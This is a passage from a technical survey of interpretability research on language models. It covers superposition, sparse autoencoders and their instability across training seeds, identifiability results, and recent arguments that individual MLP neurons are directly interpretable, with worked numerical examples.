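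d₁ = (1, 0)

d₂ = (−0.5, 0.866)

d₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

The layer's activations are the sum of the directions of the features that are on. The next layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction and replacing a negative result with zero.

| Features on | Activations | Dot products with d₁, d₂, d₃ | After the rectifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
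| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.866) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is on, interference gives each of the other two a reading of −0.5, which the rectifier removes. When two are on, both read as half their true value, and when all three are on, they cancel out. Both neurons are polysemantic, since the first responds to all three features and the second to two.

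If each feature is on 1% of the time, independently of the others, only about one input in 3,400 has more than one feature on. The triangle's average squared error is then 0.00015. Giving two features a neuron each and guessing the third would have an error of about 0.01, 65 times as much. But if each feature is on half the time, the triangle's error is 0.56 and the other arrangement's is 0.25.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was off 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it arranged all five as a pentagon. Without a rectifier, superposition never lowered the loss. Interference then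 adds the squared dot product of every ordered pair of features to the loss, so three features arranged as a triangle add 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, while leaving out one feature adds only 1.

These networks show that superposition is possible, but not that it occurs in language models. Polysemantic neurons don't prove it either. Bricken and colleagues imagine a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, each followed by a different word. If the neuron responds to one situation, the average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training would therefore favour a polysemantic neuron even with nothing in superposition. Some researchers argued in 2026 that the field had misread the evidence for superposition altogether.

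### The algorithm

If a layer does store features this way, a sparse autoencoder is a way to unpack them. It is a small second network that approximates the layer's activations h as

h ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Each dᵢ is a direction of length 1, fᵢ is a number that says how active that direction is, and b is a constant vector. The full list of directions, called the dictionary, is usually several times longer than the number of neurons, but only a few of the fᵢ are above zero for any one input. An encoder computes them with rectified units:

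fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·(h − b) + cᵢ)

Researchers run the original network on a large amount of text, record h for each word or word fragment (a token), and use gradient descent to find the b, d, e and c that minimize

loss = ‖h − b − Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, an L1 penalty, pushes activations towards zero, and λ sets its strength. The directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making every fᵢ tiny and every dᵢ long. Training uses no labels and doesn't change the original network's weights.

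*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compares the L1 penalty with four other ways to keep most of the fᵢ at zero. TopK keeps the k largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK does this across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more directions than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each direction, and HierarchicalTopK trains one autoencoder to work with several values of k.

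Training produces directions that have numbers but no names. To label one, researchers collect the texts that activate it most and ask a language model what they have in common. They then test the label, for example by "detection" or "fuzzing". In detection, a language model gets the label and some new texts, and picks the texts that should activate the direction. In fuzzing, it gets the label and texts with some words marked, and judges whether the marked words activate the direction. A label scores well if it predicts activations, but a high score doesn't show that the network uses the direction for anything.

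Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions on 8 billion activation vectors, closely studied one with 4,096 directions, and argued that the typical direction was interpretable. They looked for a simple measure of success but found none that satisfied them. They took no position on whether models are really made of such features or the features are "just a convenient post-hoc description".

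In 2024, researchers scaled the method up to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, two leading models at the time. The dictionary for GPT-4 had 16 million entries. Sharkey and colleagues report that when its reconstructions replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4. Even a dictionary that large left out a lot that the network used.

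### Two runs, two dictionaries

If the directions are properties of the network, training a second autoencoder should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They trained two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 directions, on the same layer with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed.

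The order of directions in a dictionary is arbitrary, like the order of neurons in a layer, so they paired the directions in the two dictionaries one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted a direction as shared if its dᵢ and its encoder weights both matched it to the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7. That allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees, which is still close in a layer this size, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.04.

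Only 42% of directions were shared, and the figure was 30% for Llama 3 8B with a dictionary of 131,000 directions. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's directions still appeared in no other run. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865, but its partner in the other run had a similarity of 0.10. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the network actually uses.

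Some of the disagreement comes from how people train autoencoders. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. In one comparison on Google's Gemma 2 2B, the share of matching directions rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, although the reconstructions were already close to the reference. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary's directions would stay much the same with more data.

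The share of directions that recur across runs also depends on k. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64% of directions recurred in all three runs with k = 64, but only 3% did with k = 256, where most directions almost never activated. A figure like 30% therefore reflects the particular autoencoder setup as much as the language model.

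Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and estimated, for each direction, the chance that another run would contain a similar one. The average chance was about 75%, but most directions recurred in either nearly every run or almost none. The directions that rarely recurred, the unstable ones, were active less often and more often responded to fragments of words. Removing them did little harm, even when the researchers removed four unstable directions for every stable one to make up for their rarer use.

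The unstable directions weren't random, however. Taken together, they covered much the same region of activation space in every run. It is easy to build an example of how this can happen. Suppose one run finds the directions

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

and another finds

(2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3

Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but the highest similarity between a direction in one and a direction in the other is 2/3, so the two runs share no features under the 0.7 rule. A low sharing rate can therefore mean that the runs found the same structure and divided it differently. In that case, the low rate is less of a concern for identifying which regions a network uses, but it remains a problem for naming individual directions.

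### Why the most important directions recurred least

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the directions that matter most to the network were less likely to be found again in a separate run than directions in general. They studied five language models (GPT-2, Qwen 2.5 7B and three sizes of Pythia) and ranked directions by how much the network's predictions worsened when they set a direction's activation to zero. Separate runs shared only 5–11% of the 50 most important directions, compared with 47–63% of the whole dictionary.

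They traced this to massive activations, which are extremely large values that a few neurons take on certain tokens, often the first one in a text. These values are so large that a single direction accounts for most of the variation in a layer, and for 99.9% of it in the most extreme model. The autoencoder has to reconstruct that direction accurately, but it can do so in many ways.

Suppose the activations are (10, 0), where the first coordinate is the position along the dominant direction. A dictionary can reconstruct them with one direction, (1, 0), at an activation of 10. It can also use two directions, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each at an activation of 8.33, because their second coordinates cancel. Both reconstructions are perfect, and TopK allows either one as long as k is large enough, so the directions a run learns depend on chance. Delisle and Tan call the tilted directions tiles.

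Removing one of the two tiles leaves (5, −6.67). This halves the first coordinate and introduces a large error in the second, which used to be zero. In the four models where Delisle and Tan separated the two effects, this uncancelled error alone reproduced 88–100% of the damage. Tiles therefore look extremely important partly because they were cancelling each other.

An L1 penalty should discourage tiles, since the two activations add up to 16.7 instead of 10. When the researchers added this penalty to a TopK autoencoder for GPT-2, sharing among the top 50 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards raised sharing to 73–99.5% in the affected models. These experiments make the explanation convincing. They also fit the GPT-2 result of Gerasimov and colleagues, because tiles make up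 only about 1% of a dictionary, so a random sample would contain few of them.

The repair fixes a common way of choosing which directions to study, but it does not fix seed dependence in general. Across the whole dictionary, the proportion of features shared between seeds stayed between 44% and 68%. The repair also shows that explained variance can be a misleading score. An autoencoder for Qwen explained 99.96% of the variance in the activations but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

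### Good scores on networks that learned nothing

Even if a second run found the same direction, that would not show that the language model's training produced it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They then had a language model write and test labels for 100 directions from each autoencoder.

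In many settings, especially with larger models, labels for the random networks scored about as well as labels for the trained ones. Reconstruction scores were also similar. Label scores dropped to roughly chance only in a control that replaced each occurrence of a word with fresh random noise as input to the network.

This is probably because a random network still treats the same word in a similar way each time. A direction that activates on "Tuesday" can therefore get a correct label even in an untrained network. By the test used for loan features, such a direction is not a learned feature of the language model, because no data shaped the model's weights.

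The random-network control undermines the argument that a high average label score shows an autoencoder has found what the network learned, but it doesn't show that trained networks contain nothing more than random ones. Heap and colleagues measured how many different words activate each direction. In trained networks, directions depended less on individual words in later layers, while in random networks they stayed tied to one or a few words. Bricken and colleagues had also found that label scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. The control also doesn't weaken evidence from interventions on a trained network, because a random network makes no sensible predictions to change.

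In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged but set either the autoencoder's directions or its activation patterns to random values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.69 against 0.72 on finding known concepts. On a test of editing the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. The editing result is the more worrying one, because it shows that even an intervention score did not separate trained autoencoders from partly random ones.

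Better measures can be built from images in which people have labelled the concepts. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), scores for how well directions matched those concepts fell sharply for an untrained autoencoder and for random activations, though another common score barely changed. But such measures need a list of concepts in advance, so they can't judge directions that nobody has a name for.

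### When there is only one right dictionary

Researchers who defend the method have tried to work out when its answer is unique, or identifiable. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) applies a classical result to autoencoders. The result assumes that the dictionary of directions is already known. If no direction in any set of 2m is a weighted sum of the others in that set, then an input has at most one exact reconstruction that uses m or fewer directions.

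The triangle meets this condition for m = 1 but not for m = 2, since d₁ + d₂ = −d₃. The activations (0.5, 0.866) could mean that features 1 and 2 are both on, or that feature 3 has the value −1. We can only tell these two cases apart by ruling out negative values. No fast general method can check the condition for a large dictionary.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that two runs could agree on the whole dictionary and still disagree about which directions are active. They also gave conditions under which two runs must nearly agree on both. The reconstruction has to be accurate, the data has to contain enough different combinations of directions, and directions that occur together must be close to right angles. More exactly, the length of a combination has to stay close to the length of its list of activations f:

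(1 − δ)‖f‖² ≤ ‖Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖f‖²

for some small δ.

Nelson and colleagues changed the autoencoder to meet these conditions better. One change was to compute the activations in several steps, because a single rectified unit per direction is often not enough. In the triangle, for instance, no such unit can give the right value of feature 1 for every combination of features. On artificial data built from 4,096 known directions, the new design raised the average similarity between matched directions in two runs from 0.61 to 0.999. On real activations from Pythia 160M, it did slightly worse than the standard design (0.80 against 0.81), while a simpler change that allowed negative activations reached 0.87. Nelson and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the difficulty of training. Another possible explanation is that real activations, unlike the artificial data, are not sums of a fixed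 list of directions.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that such a list exists. In their setup, every input is an exact sum of at most K "atoms" from a list of M, and every combination of K atoms occurs with varied enough strengths. They prove that any dictionary with fewer than M directions that describes the inputs exactly must sometimes use at least 2K of those directions at once. They also show that, under suitable conditions, a dictionary that is too small still recovers the most common atoms, and a larger one recovers more.

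This gives testable predictions. Researchers trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in each of the five larger ones. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions, while principal component analysis usually shared none and at most 15%. In the smaller dictionary, one direction responded to both mathematical transforms and the Transformers films. The largest dictionary had separate directions for the two.

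These results are good evidence that dictionaries share a core of directions. They are compatible with Paulo and Belrose's results, because both studies found that frequently active directions tended to recur, and a large dictionary also contains many that are rarely active. But the theory assumes that atoms exist, and a direction could recur because it is common in text rather than because the network uses it. The experiments also did not cover the internal layers of a chat model.

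Another complaint about autoencoders is that broad directions split as dictionaries grow. Bricken and colleagues saw a direction for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three: one for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes plain (ASCII) text. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that the L1 penalty produces such splits by itself. Suppose the network represents "base64" and "digit" by perpendicular directions p and c, each of length 1, so a digit in base64 gives p + c. Using both directions adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty, while a single direction of length 1 along p + c adds only √2, or about 1.41. The dictionary with the lower penalty therefore gives base64 digits their own direction, and the general base64 direction no longer activates on them.

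Feature splitting is thus not evidence that the network lacks the broad concept. Dorrell's analysis implies that features would keep splitting as the dictionary grew, but Peng and colleagues found that broad directions returned in their largest dictionaries. In one example, the smaller dictionaries no longer lost the broad direction when they were allowed to use more directions at once. Too strict a limit on that number therefore seems to cause at least some of the splitting.

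### Uses that do not need a unique dictionary

Sometimes it doesn't matter whether another run would have found the same directions. *BehaviorBox* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to find specific kinds of text on which one language model does better than another. Its input combines a vector for each word in context with the probabilities that the language models gave the word. Anyone can check a result by testing both models on new text of the same kind, and the result still holds if a second run finds different kinds. This use avoids the objections about seeds and random networks because it doesn't depend on having found the network's own features.

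Other users need directions that recur across runs but don't need a complete list. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the dictionaries of several runs, kept the directions most likely to recur, and trained briefly starting from those. The resulting dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. Lim and colleagues predicted which directions would recur from six measurements on a single run, with an AUC of 0.87. The best single predictor of recurrence was having close neighbours in the same dictionary, the opposite of what they had expected.

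Neither approach is enough for the most ambitious use. Paulo and Belrose quote the early hope that researchers could "identify and enumerate over all features in a model" and so check, for example, that it will never lie. If an auditor searches a dictionary for directions related to deception and finds none, the model might still have such a feature. An autoencoder trained with another seed could find it, it could be spread over several directions with other labels, or it could be in the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

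## Whether single neurons already are the features

Researchers train sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to respond to too many unrelated things to be named. In October 2026, the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the field as agreeing that interpretability must move beyond the neuron as its unit. That year, several groups re-examined the neurons of current language models and concluded that people can interpret most of them directly. If they are right, analysts can often skip the sparse autoencoder. They also need to worry less that a different random seed would produce different features, because a trained network has only one set of neurons.

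### Two signs per neuron

The neurons in question are in a transformer's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron.) In most current models these neurons are gated, meaning that each one computes two weighted sums of the block's input x:

g = w_gate·x and u = w_up·x

Its activation is then

a = g · σ(g) · u

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. With g = 3 and u = 2, the activation is 3 × 0.953 × 2, or about 5.7. With u = −2 it is −5.7. If g is −3 instead, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is only about 0.3 in size.

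The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers, its output vector, and adds the result to the residual stream, the running total that carries information from layer to layer. A positive activation adds the vector and a negative one subtracts it. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) shows that strong activations of one pole need an input along w_up + w_gate, while the other pole depends on the difference between w_up and w_gate. These directions are nearly perpendicular, so the poles can respond to different things, and most of the recent work treats each pole as a separate candidate feature.

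### Circuits of about 200 neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with autoencoder directions on a grammar task. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with more than 450,000 MLP neurons, unfinished sentences such as "The parents" or "The athlete that the managers". For each sentence they measured m, the model's score for the right verb form ("are") minus its score for the wrong one ("is").

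A circuit is a small set of nodes that accounts for a behaviour. Here a node is one neuron, or one autoencoder direction, at one position in the sentence. To test a circuit, the researchers set all the other nodes to their average activations and let the rest of the model run normally. Two ratios summarize the result:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with every node averaged) / (m for the whole model − m with every node averaged)

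completeness = (m with only the circuit averaged − m with every node averaged) / (m for the whole model − m with every node averaged)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose m is 4.0 for the whole model, 0.2 with every node replaced by its average, 3.8 with only the circuit left intact, and 0.4 with only the circuit's nodes averaged. Faithfulness is then (3.8 − 0.2)/(4.0 − 0.2), or about 0.95, and completeness is (0.4 − 0.2)/(4.0 − 0.2), or about 0.05.

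Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders, but they measured the output of the whole MLP block, after the neurons' contributions have been added together. No nonlinear function acts on each coordinate of that sum separately, so the coordinates lack the special status that neurons have. Arora and colleagues made two changes, one of which was to measure the neurons' own activations instead. That change gave circuits about 100 times smaller.

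The second change was a better way of choosing which neurons to include. Their method, RelP, replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same result on the current sentence. For example, it holds σ(g) at its present value. A single backward pass then gives the slope of m with respect to every neuron, and a neuron's score is

(activation on this sentence − activation on its counterpart) × slope

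If a neuron's activation is 2.0 on "The parents" and 0.5 on "The parent", and the slope is 0.3, its score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.3 = 0.45. The circuit consists of the neurons with the highest scores. The linear version is used only to pick these neurons, and the tests use the original model.

With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, roughly the same as the number of autoencoder directions needed. Results were similar for two Gemma models with a different collection of autoencoders. However, the test sentences follow only four templates. Attention also keeps working throughout the test, so the 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism.

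The study's other example is a two-step question, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The method picked out 257 neurons. The researchers selected 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed most meaningful and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this could change the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name capitals of other states. Adjusting just one "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 similar questions.

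The tidy groups are weak evidence by themselves, because people chose the 23 neurons by their descriptions after excluding 12 others by hand. The interventions are much better evidence. Arora and colleagues also concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Learned dictionaries that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski asked what learned dictionaries add beyond the neurons themselves. They studied transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input. They called a transcoder direction a "neuron feature" if its incoming and outgoing weights both closely matched those of a single neuron.

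In the later layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up from 5.9% of the dictionary in the smallest model to 37.1% in the largest. But they were active far more often than other directions, so they accounted for 58% to 83% of all activations in those layers. They were much rarer in early layers.

In a dictionary of about 32,000 directions, neuron features recurred across seeds much more often than other directions did. Of the 8,100 neuron features, 7,600 (94%) had a close match in a second run, compared with only about 2,200 (9%) of the remaining directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that neuron features may be the only consistent neuron-aligned structure that transcoders learn. Their largest dictionary, with a million directions, complicates that conclusion. About 11,500 of its directions recurred without matching a neuron, slightly more than the 10,500 recurring neuron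 features.

Neurons can also recur across separate training runs of the language model itself. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found families of neurons shared by independently trained versions of GPT-2.

The researchers then replaced MLP blocks with simplified versions. One version kept only the strongest neuron poles and passed their output through a trained linear correction. It reconstructed the blocks' outputs less accurately than a transcoder did, but kept the model's predictions closer to the original ones. The pruned neurons did badly without the correction, so the method does need a little training. The result still suggests that transcoders use part of their capacity to reproduce detail that hardly affects the model's predictions.

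The one clear advantage of transcoders over neurons was in detecting specific two-word phrases. For 75.6% of the 1,500 phrases tested, the text that most strongly activated the best transcoder direction contained the phrase, compared with almost none for neurons. This difference had not shown up in a standard probing score, because neurons scored highly on it, with an average AUC of 0.988. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a model with many more neurons, neurons matched 20.1% of the phrases.

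### The famous mixed neurons, reconsidered

If most neurons are readable, the examples that convinced people otherwise need another explanation. Cammarata offers one in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find some of those examples.

The best-known example comes from InceptionV1, an image network. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread across a set of dog neurons in the next layer. They interpreted this as superposition, in which a combination of neurons stored the car feature and later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

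Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to problems in the architecture, made worse by weak interpretability tools. When the model was retrained with ordinary architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

Superposition predicts that a network with too few neurons will make unrelated concepts share neurons, whereas Cammarata's account predicts that it will use broader categories. Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the smaller ones did use broader categories, such as one car neuron for many kinds of car. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises a related result in which layers restricted to very few neurons seemed to stay interpretable.

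These experiments are a good challenge to the claim that image networks pack concepts together arbitrarily. They don't refute the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, where keeping features apart lowered the loss. The trade-off may be different in a real network, where merging two kinds of car barely raises the loss if their labels have little effect on it.

Cammarata describes neurons in language models that come to detect a wider range of text during training, and calls this recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Somebody who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

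In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles had a single main job, though many of these also had "related offshoots". About 7% more had two jobs that belonged together, and Cammarata could not yet explain the remaining 2–4%. By contrast, the median neuron in the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023 scored 0 out of 14 on their rubric, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it.

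Cammarata warns against relying on the 90% figure, which depends on how many weak activations one includes and what one considers a single thing. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its apparently unrelated activations occur just before the word "boat", a pattern one tool missed because it used only the preceding text. In small samples limited to strong activations, Cammarata puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%.

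A determined reader can connect almost any two topics, so it may be too easy to call a neuron's second job a "related offshoot" of its first. Following the neuron through training helps, because it shows whether the second job grew out of the first. Another useful control would be to mix examples from two different neurons and count how often raters still report one job.

### Testing what people write about a neuron

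Goodfire's technical paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) relies less on raters' impressions. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small groups of neurons called experts.

Removing the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations on every forward pass raised the model's loss by 2.9%. For each token, this left the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in a layer's chosen experts.

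They then traced which earlier neurons caused each strong activation and which later neurons it affected, and grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered overwhelmingly more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. The researchers then tested whether another model could use a description to predict when the neuron would activate, simulate its activations, and write new text that activated it.

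The judge was 95% accurate at telling passages that activate the neuron from random text. Random text makes this an easy test. If a neuron responds only to Denver, the description "Colorado" would probably pass, because few random passages mention the state. The judge would also raise many false alarms for neurons that are rarely active. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time both on passages that activate it and on those that don't. Searching 1,000 passages would then give about 50 false alarms and one correct match.

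The 73% figure comes from simulation. Removing a neuron raises the loss, and putting simulated activations in its place undoes some of the damage:

share recovered = damage undone by the simulated activations / most damage that a replacement could undo

This test covered only strong activations. The score is also relative to the best possible replacement, so it doesn't mean that the description explains 73% of what the neuron does. Suppose removal raised the loss by 0.010 and the best possible replacement could undo 0.008 of that. A score of 73% would then mean undoing 0.0058, or 58% of the increase. Simulation is still the most demanding of the three tests, because it requires the right activation strength at each token and measures the effect on the model's predictions.

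In the third test, a model wrote text based on the description, and some of that text activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the neuron responds to what the description names, but it doesn't rule out that the neuron also responds to something else.

### Judging a neuron by what it adds

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes neurons by what they add to the model's output, whereas most descriptions start from the texts that activate them.

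One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes "John" a more likely answer. An automatic description based on the neuron's inputs does not mention John.

To translate output vectors into words, Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, which builds on a technique that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced to find concepts a model is ready to put into words. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, a largely AI-written page, explains the calculation. One nudges the residual stream at some layer, records how the final layer moves, and averages the response over many texts. The result is a matrix J. Multiplying by U, the table that turns the final layer into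 a score for each word, gives

word scores = U · J · (output vector)

For the "John" neuron, the relevant activations are negative, so one reads the output vector with its sign reversed.

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They measured what neurons add, not what activates them, so this result isn't directly comparable to the much weaker-looking input-based results. Each pole always adds the same vector in varying amounts, so a pole that responds to twenty unrelated topics can still have one readable output. The finding is more useful for understanding how a neuron affects the next word than for predicting when it will be active.

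They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. They agree with earlier work that one usually has to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But these neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still follow how the model recalled it.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) is less optimistic. It identifies 27 neurons that people can read individually, all of which help route information. It classes about 3,040 others as entangled because they store knowledge jointly, and recommends sparse autoencoders for those. The two studies may disagree less than they seem to, since both find that facts are spread over many neurons and differ on whether each neuron's share makes sense alone.

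The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tests practical uses of neurons. It selected them using their descriptions, the texts that activate them and their J-lens readings, without training a detector on labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than trained classifiers. Intervening on neurons changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Neurons therefore look most useful before a developer has labelled examples, since a trained classifier is still the better choice when there are plenty of them.

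### Weak activations and unusual texts

Most of the results that favour single neurons concern strong activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski found neurons about as interpretable as transcoder directions when they compared only the strongest activations, but noticeably less interpretable when they sampled from the whole range. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even the neurons most associated with a concept also respond to other concepts, but that different concepts tend to produce activations of different strengths. An analyst who discards weak activations could therefore miss whole concepts.

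The small rise in loss suggests that weak activations do little on average, but a small average rise could still include rare, large failures. If a model's loss is 2.00, a 2.9% rise adds 0.058. That could be an extra 0.058 on every token, which would hardly matter, or an extra 5.8 on one token in a hundred and nothing on the rest, which would make the correct token about 330 times less likely where the failures occur.

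The choice of text affects this too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that a useful theory should predict behaviour in situations nobody has examined, and calls for tests on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. This applies equally to autoencoders, and matters most in safety work, where researchers look for behaviour that ordinary text rarely brings out.

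### More neurons in larger models

The 2.9% result comes from one model. In a small pseudonymous study, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, kept the same limit on the rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the larger model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed still rose about twentyfold. The other families of ordinary (dense) models showed smaller increases:

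| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Part of the increase could come from the measure. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so a limit of 2.9% of that loss is stricter for them. The counts also cover everything the model does with a token, whereas each circuit of about 200 neurons explains one behaviour. An analyst with a specific question may never need to look at most of the 286,000, but the trend is discouraging for anyone hoping to interpret a whole model.

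The study also qualifies Goodfire's figure. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a "shared expert" that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. With the shared expert included, their rule kept about 18% of the model's active neurons, rather than 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, 12% were enough to stay within the limit.

Experts may also look more selective than they are. If a router sends only chemistry text to one expert, every neuron in it will seem to be about chemistry. In two other models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a simple clustering program instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being routed.

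### Disputes that experiments can settle, and one that they can't

Several of these disagreements are about facts, and experiments could settle them. Researchers can search for neurons that recover a hidden car from a set of dog neurons. They can remove weak activations and test jailbreaks separately from ordinary text, or check whether descriptions written for one collection of texts predict activations in another. They can also repeat Goodfire's simulation test on dense models. The 2026 results leave most of these questions open.

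Two people could agree on every activation of that neuron and still disagree about whether the Titanic, other voyages and steam engines count as one job or three. A similar disagreement can arise over a transcoder direction that copies a neuron but is active less often. In one layer of Gemma 3, the typical direction of this kind was active about a third as often as its neuron. It could be seen as a purer version of the neuron's feature or as a fragment of it.

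If a feature is any quantity that a model computes from its input and uses to produce its output, then every neuron that affects the output is a feature, even if no one can describe it. Directions that combine several neurons can be features too, like the "mine" and "yours" directions in Othello-GPT. A list of neurons may therefore leave out features even when the neurons are readable, but finding useful directions doesn't show that neurons are the wrong units of analysis.

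How finely to divide a neuron's activity into features depends on the purpose. Someone predicting when the model will say "John" can reasonably treat the "John" neuron as one feature. A developer trying to make the model forget a password-cracking tool should treat it as at least two, because switching the neuron off could also affect the answer about the Gospel.
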